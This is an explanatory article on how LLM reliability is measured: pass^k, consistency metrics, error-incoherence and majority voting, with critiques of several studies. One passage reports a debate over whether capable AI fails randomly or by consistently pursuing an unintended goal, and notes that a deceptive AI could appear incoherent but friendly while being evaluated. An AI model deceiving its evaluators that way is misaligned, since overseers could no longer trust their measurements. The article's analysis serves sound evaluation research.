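A system with a leaderboard accuracy of 60% may therefore succeed five times in a row anywhere from 8% to 60% of the time. Raising 60% to the fifth power gives only the lowest possible rate, 8%, which applies when every item is equally difficult for the system.

In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (2026), Zhou, Choi and colleagues gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on the programming site LeetCode and had an automatic judge test each program. They ran every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, at a temperature of 0.3 where the model allowed it. They call pass^5 the "perfect stability rate". Newer versions have since replaced many of the models.

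Across the 32 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy and pass^5 had a correlation of 0.985. It would be easy to conclude that accuracy already tells a buyer nearly everything about stability, but pass^5 is partly a measure of accuracy, and the models' accuracies ranged from about 30% to 86%. With so wide a range, the two were bound to rise together. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the gap between the two figures, which varied a great deal. These are four of the models with the detailed prompt:

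| Model | Accuracy | pass^5 | Gap (points) | Average variance between runs on a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% | 2.4 | 0.009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43.0% | 9.8 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% | 17.8 | 0.070 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% | 11.2 | 0.034 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was one point more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the number of problems it solved in every one of the five runs was seven lower. Similarly, when o4-mini received the minimal prompt instead of the detailed one, its accuracy fell by 0.6 points, while its pass^5, the share of problems solved in all five runs, fell by 6. With only 100 problems, some of these differences may be due to chance.

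The last column measures consistency in a way that depends less on accuracy. For the 16 models with the detailed prompt, its correlation with accuracy is only about 0.37. The correlation is positive, so the more accurate models varied slightly more. Much of this comes from the weakest models, which failed most problems every time and so had little room to vary. The figure of 0.985 is therefore very little evidence about whether better models are more consistent.

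Variation can also be concentrated in a minority of tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The model passed 24 tasks at least once (a pass@5 of 27.6%) but only 12 every time (a pass^5 of 13.8%). Its accuracy across all runs was 19.3%. The 12 tasks it passed only some of the time had an average of two successful runs out of five.

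Sediqin and colleagues also split the variance of the scores, which allow partial credit, into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks. The ICC is therefore 0.78, which many studies would call good. The median task had a standard deviation of only 0.007, mostly because the model's result was the same every time. But half of the 24 tasks that the model can do were unreliable, and a company deciding which tasks to hand over would care most about those 24.

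The amount of variation was hard to estimate. In the 87-task experiment, 25% of the tasks moved between the benchmark's pass, partial and fail bands. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 50 of those tasks, with the same model and settings, 46% did. They conclude that a verdict based on five runs is only a sample. However, they chose the 50 tasks to cover every difficulty level and band, which may have raised the share of tasks that tend to vary.

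Newer models have the same problem. Sediqin and colleagues applied their method to public results from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for five models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models recorded 180 passes in total on the first of five runs. In 68 of these (38%), the same model failed the same task in at least one of the other four runs. A leaderboard based on one run per task would have counted all 180 as successes.

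### Estimates from a single item

The unbiased formulas work well as averages over many items but can be very misleading for a single item. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%, and they interpret this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If the agent's success probability really is 0.8, that chance is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

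The formula is still unbiased. With ten runs, its estimate of pass^8 can take only four values:

| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result if p = 0.8 | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |

Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average exactly 16.8%, but only a result of nine successes in ten attempts gives an estimate close to that. About 73% of the time, the estimate will be 0%, 2.2% or 100%. These errors largely cancel out over a few hundred items, but not for a single item, where it is better to report the success rate itself, 8 out of 10, with its uncertainty.

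The same difficulty affects Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment, in which they ran combinations of a customer-support task and a simulated personality 16 times each. When the agent had to check whether a refund was possible, its success rate was between 0.88 and 0.94, but its pass^8 was between 0.23 and 0.50. They present this as a gap in reliability that a single run would hide. Long streaks of success are less likely than single successes, but a pass^8 of 0.23 corresponds to two failures in 16 runs, and 0.50 corresponds to one. When k is large, a single run can halve the estimate for an item.

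### Agreement on the wrong answer

Since pass^k ignores what a system does when it fails, it has to be combined with another figure to separate A from C. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, provide one. In their benchmark, agents search real hospital records to answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. Because two runs can be wrong in different ways, full agreement between all k runs splits into two parts:

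Full agreement = pass^k + share of cases in which every run gives the same wrong verdict

Full agreement is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for System A, 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 for C, and 0 for B. The second term in each sum is agreement on errors, which accounts for 0.4 of A's total.

Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on 148 cases. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of cases:

| System | Always right | Sometimes right | Always wrong, same verdict | Always wrong, different verdicts |
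|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 | 27 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 25 | 20 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 32 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71 | 36 | 31 | 10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict in all three attempts on 116 cases, compared with 114 for GPT-5.5, but its pass^3 was lower because it repeated the same wrong verdict on eight more cases than GPT-5.5 did. Ranking the two models by agreement alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. When GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict three times, that verdict was wrong in 30% of cases.

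Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the systems are mostly "stably" wrong, so repeating a question will not expose the error. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Counted by run, 48% to 64% of errors, depending on the system, were wrong verdicts that were identical in all three runs. A second or third run would therefore have raised doubts about the remaining 36% to 52%.

Some of the repeated errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. The reference verdicts came mainly from a vote among three AI systems, and clinicians disagreed with 6 of the 70 clear-majority verdicts they checked. If the key is wrong and the system is consistently right, the case appears in the table as a repeated wrong verdict.

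### Consistency in outcomes, actions and costs

An agent can succeed in every run and still behave differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure this variation, defining three kinds of consistency for agents.

Outcome consistency is the (2p − 1)² measure from the first section, averaged over the tasks. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, which is corrected in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

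Trajectory consistency measures how similar an agent's actions are across runs, in two ways. The first is based only on how often each type of action occurs. It is 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of runs, which is 0 when two runs use the same mix of actions and 1 when they have none in common. The second is based on the order of the actions. For each pair of runs, the number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other is divided by the length of the longer sequence, and the average is subtracted from 1.

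Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and tests it in one run, but reads, tests and edits in the next. The mix of actions is the same, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of its three steps, so the second score is 0.33. Both runs may produce working code, but a colleague who has to review or undo the agent's work can't rely on the steps happening in the same order.

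Resource consistency measures how much costs vary, including money, time and calls to other services. For each resource, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the mean. They average the results and convert the average to a scale from 0 to 1:

Resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean)

An agent whose costs never change scores 1. If the standard deviation is half the mean, it scores 0.61.

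These kinds of consistency don't always go together, so the number of steps, though easy to count, seems a poor substitute for comparing what an agent did. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that Claude's number of steps varied least among four models used as coding agents, by 18% of the mean, but its runs used very different commands and its submitted code changes had an average similarity of only 0.13. Gemini's number of steps varied by 45%, but its submitted changes were more alike, at 0.42, partly because it got stuck repeating commands.

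Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Besides consistency, they measured robustness (whether performance holds up under faults and rewording), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (whether it breaks rules, and how much harm that does).

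Their main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Over two years of releases, their overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The more specific findings on consistency were:

- Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time.
- Agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run, but performed them in different orders.
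- Costs varied widely, especially on GAIA, and for most models they became less predictable on harder tasks.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

Progress in other areas was uneven. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. Most models handled technical faults well, but many were still sensitive to changes in the wording of the instructions.

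Differences in temperature settings weaken the comparison between models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models don't let users choose it, so those ran on the provider's default settings. This may have made some older and simpler models look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The settings can't fully explain the differences between models, since the reasoning models were still generally more reliable. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, and a different one might have given different results.

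### Whether outcome consistency is independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. Outcome consistency is independent in one sense, because a system can score 1 at any level of accuracy, even by failing every task in every run.

But accuracy limits how low the score can go. If a is the accuracy, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is its value when every task has the same success probability:

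| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.04 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.36 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.81 |

A very good system and a very bad one will both score high on outcome consistency, and only systems in the middle can score close to 0. This affects the finding about smaller models, because a weak model that fails most of the hard tasks every time will score high without being dependable. Whether larger models are less consistent is disputed, and this measure can't settle the question unless the models have similar accuracy.

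The score also depends on the number of runs, because researchers have to use the observed success rate in place of p. With K runs per task, this adds 4p(1 − p)/K to the score on average. A task that the agent passes half the time should score 0, but it will score 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.05 with 20. Two studies with different numbers of runs could therefore report different consistency for the same agent.

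A simple correction is to double the share of pairs of runs with the same outcome and subtract 1. This gives the right value on average for any number of runs, although it can be negative for a single task or a small set of tasks. 40% of System B's pairs match, so its corrected score is −0.2 instead of 0.04.

For true success probabilities, there is also an exact link to pass^2:

Outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (accuracy − pass^2)

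Anyone who reports accuracy and pass^2 has therefore already reported outcome consistency. This is the best answer to the complaint that pass^k mixes two properties, because readers can separate them when accuracy is also reported.

One passage in Rabanser and colleagues' appendix still describes the measure as adjusted for the greatest variance possible "at a given accuracy level", but the formula divides by 0.25, the greatest variance any right-or-wrong outcome can have. Dividing by a(1 − a), the variance possible at the system's own accuracy, and subtracting the result from 1 would instead give the ICC, which can be zero even for a system that almost always succeeds.

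### Whether reliability becomes redundant

Reliability is worth measuring separately even for highly capable models, because two models with equal accuracy below 100% can still differ as Systems A and B do, with one always failing on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would have consistent outcomes, but they argue that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

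The objection is partly right for outcome consistency, since the range of possible scores narrows as accuracy rises. At 95% accuracy, the two models in that example would score 1 and 0.81, whereas at 60% they would score 1 and 0.04. But a small difference in score can still mean a large practical difference when an agent does the same job many times. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.96, but only a 37% chance of completing the same task 100 times without a failure. An agent with the same accuracy that always fails on the same one task in a hundred will complete each of the other 99 every time.

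If a system were perfectly accurate, measuring the consistency of its outcomes would be redundant, but other kinds of consistency, such as in resource use, would still need measuring. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. Even if both runs were correct, the company paying for them would be unable to plan its budget.

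## Splitting errors into systematic and random parts

The bias-variance decomposition, a standard tool in statistics, splits a system's error into a systematic part and a random part. Researchers have used it to study whether more capable models fail more randomly, and they disagree, largely because they measure different things.

### The split on one item

For numerical results, the decomposition is:

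Average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average result and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their average. The first kitchen scale, which read 1,019, 1,020 and 1,021 grams for a 1,000-gram object, has a squared bias of 400 and a variance of 0.67, so nearly all its error is systematic. The second, which read 970, 1,000 and 1,030, has no bias and a variance of 600, so all its error is random.

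In machine learning, variance usually means differences between models trained on different data or from different random starting points. For repeated outputs, the model stays fixed and only the run changes.

The same formula works for right and wrong answers. Score a correct run 1 and a wrong run 0, so that the target is always 1, and let p be the success probability. A wrong run has a squared error of 1 and a correct run has none, so the average error is 1 − p. The average score is p, which falls short of the target by 1 − p. This gives:

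Error = 1 − p

Bias² = (1 − p)²

Variance = p(1 − p)

The last two add up to (1 − p)(1 − p + p), which is 1 − p, as they should. Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. On any item that the system sometimes gets wrong, the random share of the error is therefore simply the success probability:

| Success probability | Error | Bias² | Variance | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
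| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The first and last rows have the same variance, and two runs have the same outcome 82% of the time in both. The random share is nine times as high in the last row because the variance is divided by a much smaller total error. When a system gets better at an item, its random share on that item always rises, even when its outcomes become more stable.

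For a set of items, researchers can divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. This share is the chance that a second attempt at the same item will succeed after a randomly chosen run has failed. It can fall even as accuracy rises. If a system starts passing every time on items it used to pass half the time, the only errors left are on items it always fails, and the share falls to zero.

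### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made this share their main measure and called it error-incoherence:

Error-incoherence = sum of variances / sum of errors

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means that all its errors are random. Hägele and colleagues leave out how many errors there are because they care mainly about what the errors look like.

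For multiple-choice questions, their main version uses log loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the right answer. Let f be the probabilities for the options in one run, and let f̄ be the geometric mean of f over all runs, rescaled to add up to 1. Then:

Error = average over runs of −ln f(right answer)

Bias² = −ln f̄(right answer)

Variance = error − bias²

The variance equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from f̄ to f, which measures how far each run's probabilities are from the average. When a run returns only a letter, that option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every probability.

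They tested three leading models of mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All of these models are now dated. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. For SWE-bench, they used the pass/fail version and treated each automatic test of the repaired code as an item.

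The researchers collected at least 30 outputs per item. In a check with 100 outputs per GPQA question from o3-mini, the overall estimates stabilized at about 30 outputs per question, although estimates for single questions did not necessarily do so. Small samples tend to underestimate the variance. For pass/fail scores, the simple variance formula gives a result that is too low by a fifth on average with five runs, and by a thirtieth with 30.

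For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues generated the 30 outputs by using ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and running each set three times. Some of what they count as random error therefore comes from changes in the prompt, and would be systematic for a user whose prompt never changes.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer, across all the models and tasks. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much the model wrote before answering, or by the number of actions it took on SWE-bench, then divided them into equal groups and compared the groups. Models also wrote more on harder questions, so the result could have been an effect of difficulty.

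To separate the two, they split the outputs for each GPQA question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than the median for that question. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but a much larger share of the errors was random in the longer half. SWE-bench gave a similar result. Since both halves contained the same questions, differences in accuracy can't easily explain the gap.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can make several look plausible. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. The critique doesn't test this explanation, but it weakens the claim that something in the models becomes less stable as they reason. Even if the explanation is right, a user would still see more scattered errors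 after long reasoning.

Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several outputs had a much clearer effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 outputs per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged its stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same.

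The results on model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted 5,700 MMLU questions into equal groups by difficulty, which they estimated from the length of the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were less random on the easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the paper calls the second trend noisy. As size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Larger Gemma 3 models also had a higher random share of error on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models did not. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted the random share of error better than size did.

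Two further experiments suggested more clearly that larger or smarter systems are less coherent, but neither measured repeated runs of a language model on the same item. In one, small networks learned to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The networks used greedy decoding, and the variance came from 4,096 different starting points. The other was a survey of people's impressions. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent.

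### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that if the errors of capable models on long tasks are mostly random, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal their makers did not intend. The second kind of failure is a common fear about very capable AI, and it would appear as bias. Their example of an accident is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They add that consistently pursuing a badly chosen training goal would remain a danger, and they recommend more research on that problem.

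The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Most of the measured bias comes from choosing the wrong exam answer or writing code that fails a test, and a model can do either consistently because it lacks knowledge or skill. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post by a writer using the name RobertM, makes this objection. RobertM also points out that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, although it hardly ever failed. A broken model that always gave the same output would count as coherent.

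Two of the paper's authors replied. One conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The other, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, accepted the point about the broken model but defended the paper. He argued that a model with mostly random errors would be safer than one with the same amount of systematic error, because it would not pursue the same wrong goal from run to run. He also argued that a deceptive AI would show up in the measure as bias. In a reply to another commenter, RobertM had argued that such an AI could look incoherent but friendly while people were measuring it.

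The authors revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein still expects the errors of smarter models to become more random in practice, because people will give them longer tasks. That prediction depends on the finding about reasoning length, which has better support than the finding about model size.

### A second analysis of the same data

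In an appendix to their October 2026 paper measuring contradictions between outputs, Graham and colleagues showed that error-incoherence depends strongly on whether the most common answer is right. If a model answers a three-option question nine times and is right eight times, the geometric mean, after rescaling, gives the one wrong answer a probability of less than one in a billion. The average prediction is therefore almost perfectly correct, so the bias is almost zero and the formula counts the single mistake as entirely random.

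When each output is a single letter, simple formulas come close to the exact values. Let p_g be the share of runs that gave the right answer and p_m the modal share:

Error ≈ (1 − p_g) × 27.6

Bias² ≈ (p_m − p_g) × 27.6

Variance ≈ (1 − p_m) × 27.6

The constant is −ln(10⁻¹²), the penalty for one wrong answer. It cancels out in the ratio, so error-incoherence is roughly (1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g). Graham and colleagues scored four invented sets of nine answers with the original paper's code. The last two columns add the pass/fail share and pairwise agreement for comparison:

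| Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence | Pass/fail random share | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The first two rows are equally consistent, but one gets the highest possible score for incoherence and the other a very low one. The third row also scores slightly higher than the fourth, whose answers are spread evenly over the options.

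These scores are calculated correctly. A majority vote would remove all the error in the first row, so it is reasonable to call that error random. But it is misleading to call a model incoherent when it gives the same correct answer eight times out of nine.

The problem also arises with whole sets of questions, where error-incoherence is roughly the number of runs that differ from the modal answer divided by the number of wrong runs. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller model gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions and is right in eight of ten runs on each of the others. The larger model gives the same wrong answer every time on one question and is right in nine of ten runs on each of the others.

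| Model | Accuracy | Runs that differ from the modal answer | Wrong runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40% | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Larger | 81% | 9 | 19 | 0.47 |

The larger model is more accurate and departs from its usual answer slightly less often, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high because it has far fewer consistent mistakes. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with model size.

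They then applied four other measures to the outputs of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two runs disagree
- how often a run differs from the modal answer
- how often the model is wrong on questions it usually gets right

In every family, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The four measures also fell on GPQA, on both the full set and its hardest fifth. Only the last of the four uses the answer key.

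### What the criticism leaves standing

The two sets of results are compatible. If bias and variance both fall as models grow, but bias falls faster, larger models will give more consistent answers and a larger share of their remaining errors will be random. Hägele and colleagues reported this pattern for Qwen3 on hard questions. A company deciding whether to retry failed tasks would want to know the random share of errors, but to estimate how often customers will get conflicting answers, it needs the amount of variance. The new analysis still undermines the claim that larger models are often "more incoherent" in any ordinary sense.

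The simple formulas also don't apply to the main multiple-choice results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, because those models had to state a probability for every option. Suppose a model states the same probabilities in every run, with 0.9 for the right answer. All its error is then bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead returned single letters and was right in 90% of runs, its error-incoherence would be about 1. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both formats, but the example shows that the values can be very different.

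Graham and colleagues did not re-examine the finding about reasoning length. If anything, one would expect the opposite result from their formulas, because the most common answer is wrong more often on hard questions, which lowers error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the new analysis.

### The three systems again

The shop's three systems, each 60% accurate, show how much the choice of formula matters. The middle column uses the Brier score, a squared-error version that Hägele and colleagues also tried. It compares the probabilities of all the options with the right answer.

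| System | Pass/fail | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.74 |

System A repeats its mistakes exactly, so none of its error is random under any formula. System B answers each question correctly in three of five runs. Under pass/fail scoring, the random share of its error is 0.6, the same as its success rate. Under log loss, the random share is 1 because B's most common answer is right on every question.

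The split changes most for C, which gives five different wrong answers on questions 7 to 10. Pass/fail scoring turns these into identical zeros, so the whole error counts as systematic. Log loss compares the answers themselves, and no wrong answer recurs, so about three-quarters of the error counts as random. (The simple formula gives 0.80, but the exact value is a little lower because the five answers are tied.) Both descriptions are accurate because C is certain to fail on these questions, but its specific answers are unpredictable. A majority vote would not help, even though most of the error is "random" under log loss.

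### Why findings on model size conflict

The difference between outcomes and answers may explain much of the disagreement about model size. A small model might give five different wrong answers to a hard question, as C does on question 7, while a larger model gets it right three times and gives two different wrong answers, as B does.

| Measure | Small model | Larger model | More consistent model |
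|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)² | 1 | 0.04 | Small |
| Random share of error, pass/fail | 0 | 0.6 | Small |
| Random share of error, log loss | 0.74 | 1.0 | Small |
| Pairwise agreement in answers | 0 | 0.3 | Larger |
| Entropy of answers (nats) | 1.61 | 0.95 | Larger |

A weak model that fails hard items every time scores well on both outcome consistency and the pass/fail share, while a model that has begun to succeed on those items scores worse. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that agents built on smaller models were often as consistent as those built on larger ones. Log loss does reflect C's scattered answers, but the small model still scores better on it because all the error counts as random when the most common answer is right.

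A weak model scores well on measures of agreement between answers only if it repeats the same wrong answer. In Graham and colleagues' analysis, the smallest models had higher entropy, which suggests that weak models more often give varying answers, at least on hard multiple-choice questions.

No study has tested this explanation directly. Graham and colleagues compared model sizes within only three older open-weight families, and multiple-choice exams differ greatly from the agent tasks on which smaller models looked consistent. A fairer comparison would use items on which the small and large models have similar success rates, and report bias and variance separately as well as the ratio.

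## Whether consistent answers are more likely to be correct

Developers often use agreement between runs as a stand-in for correctness because measuring it requires no answer key. Most studies that have tested this found that consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones. But the advantage ranges from large to almost zero, and sometimes most of a model's errors are consistent.

### The argument for trusting agreement

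Developers use agreement in two ways. In majority voting, they run a model several times on a question and return the modal answer. Wang and colleagues published this method for language models in 2023 under the name "self-consistency". In disagreement-based error detection, they accept an answer only if enough runs agree, and send the rest to a person. (Semantic entropy is one way to measure the disagreement.)

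The argument for both has three premises:

1. Correct runs all give the same answer, while wrong runs give different ones.
2. Runs err independently, so a mistake in one run doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next.
3. The correct answer is the one the model is most likely to give.

If wrong answers vary from run to run, several runs will rarely agree on the same one, so agreement suggests that an answer is correct, while disagreement suggests a possible error. If the runs are independent, each extra run adds new evidence. If the correct answer is also the most probable one, it will win a vote among the runs, given enough of them.

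On a question with only two options, wrong answers can't scatter, so everything depends on the other two premises. Suppose each run has a 0.6 chance of being right. A majority of five runs is right if three, four or all five are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

If each run has a 0.4 chance of being right, the same calculation gives the majority a 0.32 chance. Voting makes a likely answer more likely, whether or not it is right. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives the general result, the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. As the number of independent voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if each voter has a better than even chance of being right, and 0 if each has a worse than even chance.

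With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the most common answer across enough samples will almost always be correct.

Here is what both methods do for the shop's three systems, with five runs per question:

| System | Accuracy of single runs | Accuracy after voting | Questions where at least 3 runs agree | Shared answer right |
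|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| B | 60% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 6 | 6 |

Voting helps only B, disagreement between runs flags only C's errors, and neither method helps A. The threshold for agreement also matters, because if the shop required all five runs to agree, it would reject all of B's answers, even though B's most common answer is always right.

### Why 60% does not always become 68%

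Repeated runs on one question are independent draws, at least apart from effects such as caching. The mistake is to assume that a model's overall accuracy applies to every question. These are the three invented systems from the discussion of pass^k, now answering two-option questions:

| Success probabilities | Single run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 60% | 68% |
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on the other half | 60% | 58% |
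| 1 on six questions in ten, 0 on the rest | 60% | 60% |

Voting makes the second system slightly worse. It raises the success rate from 0.9 to 0.99 on the easier half, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.16 on the harder half.

Across a whole set of questions, differences in difficulty make runs' errors correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters, each with accuracy p, whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ:

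Variance = (p(1 − p) / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

By this measure, N votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N is. For repeated runs of one system, ρ is the ICC on correctness. An ICC of 0.78, like the one from the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long professional tasks, would make five runs equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes.

The same formula applies to votes between different models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) combines stock-market predictions from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual figure was 59.9%, because the correlation was 0.96 and the three votes were worth about one. (Panels of judge models have the same problem.)

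### Consistent errors on financial questions

Zhang and colleagues measured how many wrong answers would pass a consistency test. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, an exam on analysing market trends, and FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. The exams are multiple-choice, while FinQA's answers are free-form.

They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions of each alteration. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the original and altered versions. Each of the 23,170 observations is one question with one kind of alteration, so each question counts many times.

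For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score was:

Consistency = 1 − H / ln n

H is the entropy of the n answers. Four matching answers score 1, and three matching answers with one exception score 0.59. Zhang and colleagues called an answer consistent if it scored at least 0.8, so with four answers all of them had to match. Their four quadrants give these error rates:

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
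|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistency was clearly informative, since inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones. But consistent answers still accounted for 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014), because there were almost nine times as many of them.

Whether the test is good enough depends on its purpose. A reviewer who checked only the inconsistent answers would look at 10% of the total and find 40% of the errors, which is an efficient use of time. But if a company published the rest unchecked, 5.8% of them would still be wrong, compared with 8.7% of all answers.

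Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, which they interpret as a stable preference for a particular mistake. This figure adds less than it seems to, because it matches the share of consistent errors that came from the three multiple-choice sets (942 of 1,213). FinQA accounts for the other 271. Apparently every consistent multiple-choice error was identical across versions, as the threshold would guarantee, and no FinQA error counted as identical, perhaps because the models formatted the same number differently.

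Their finding that the threshold hardly matters has a similar explanation. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced consistent errors only from 7.2% to 5.05% of observations, and the error rate levelled off at a threshold of about 0.6. But four answers can't produce a score between 0.59 and 1, so moving the threshold within that gap has no effect.

The two models also shared 159 consistent errors on the 4,264 observations they had in common, about 3.5 times the 45 that Zhang and colleagues expected if the models erred independently. The 45 seems to be the expected number of shared errors of any kind, and the models shared 282 of those, so the real excess may be larger. Some of the overlap probably comes from questions that are hard for any model, and mistakes in the answer key would add to it. Whatever the cause, agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it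 would be if their errors were independent.

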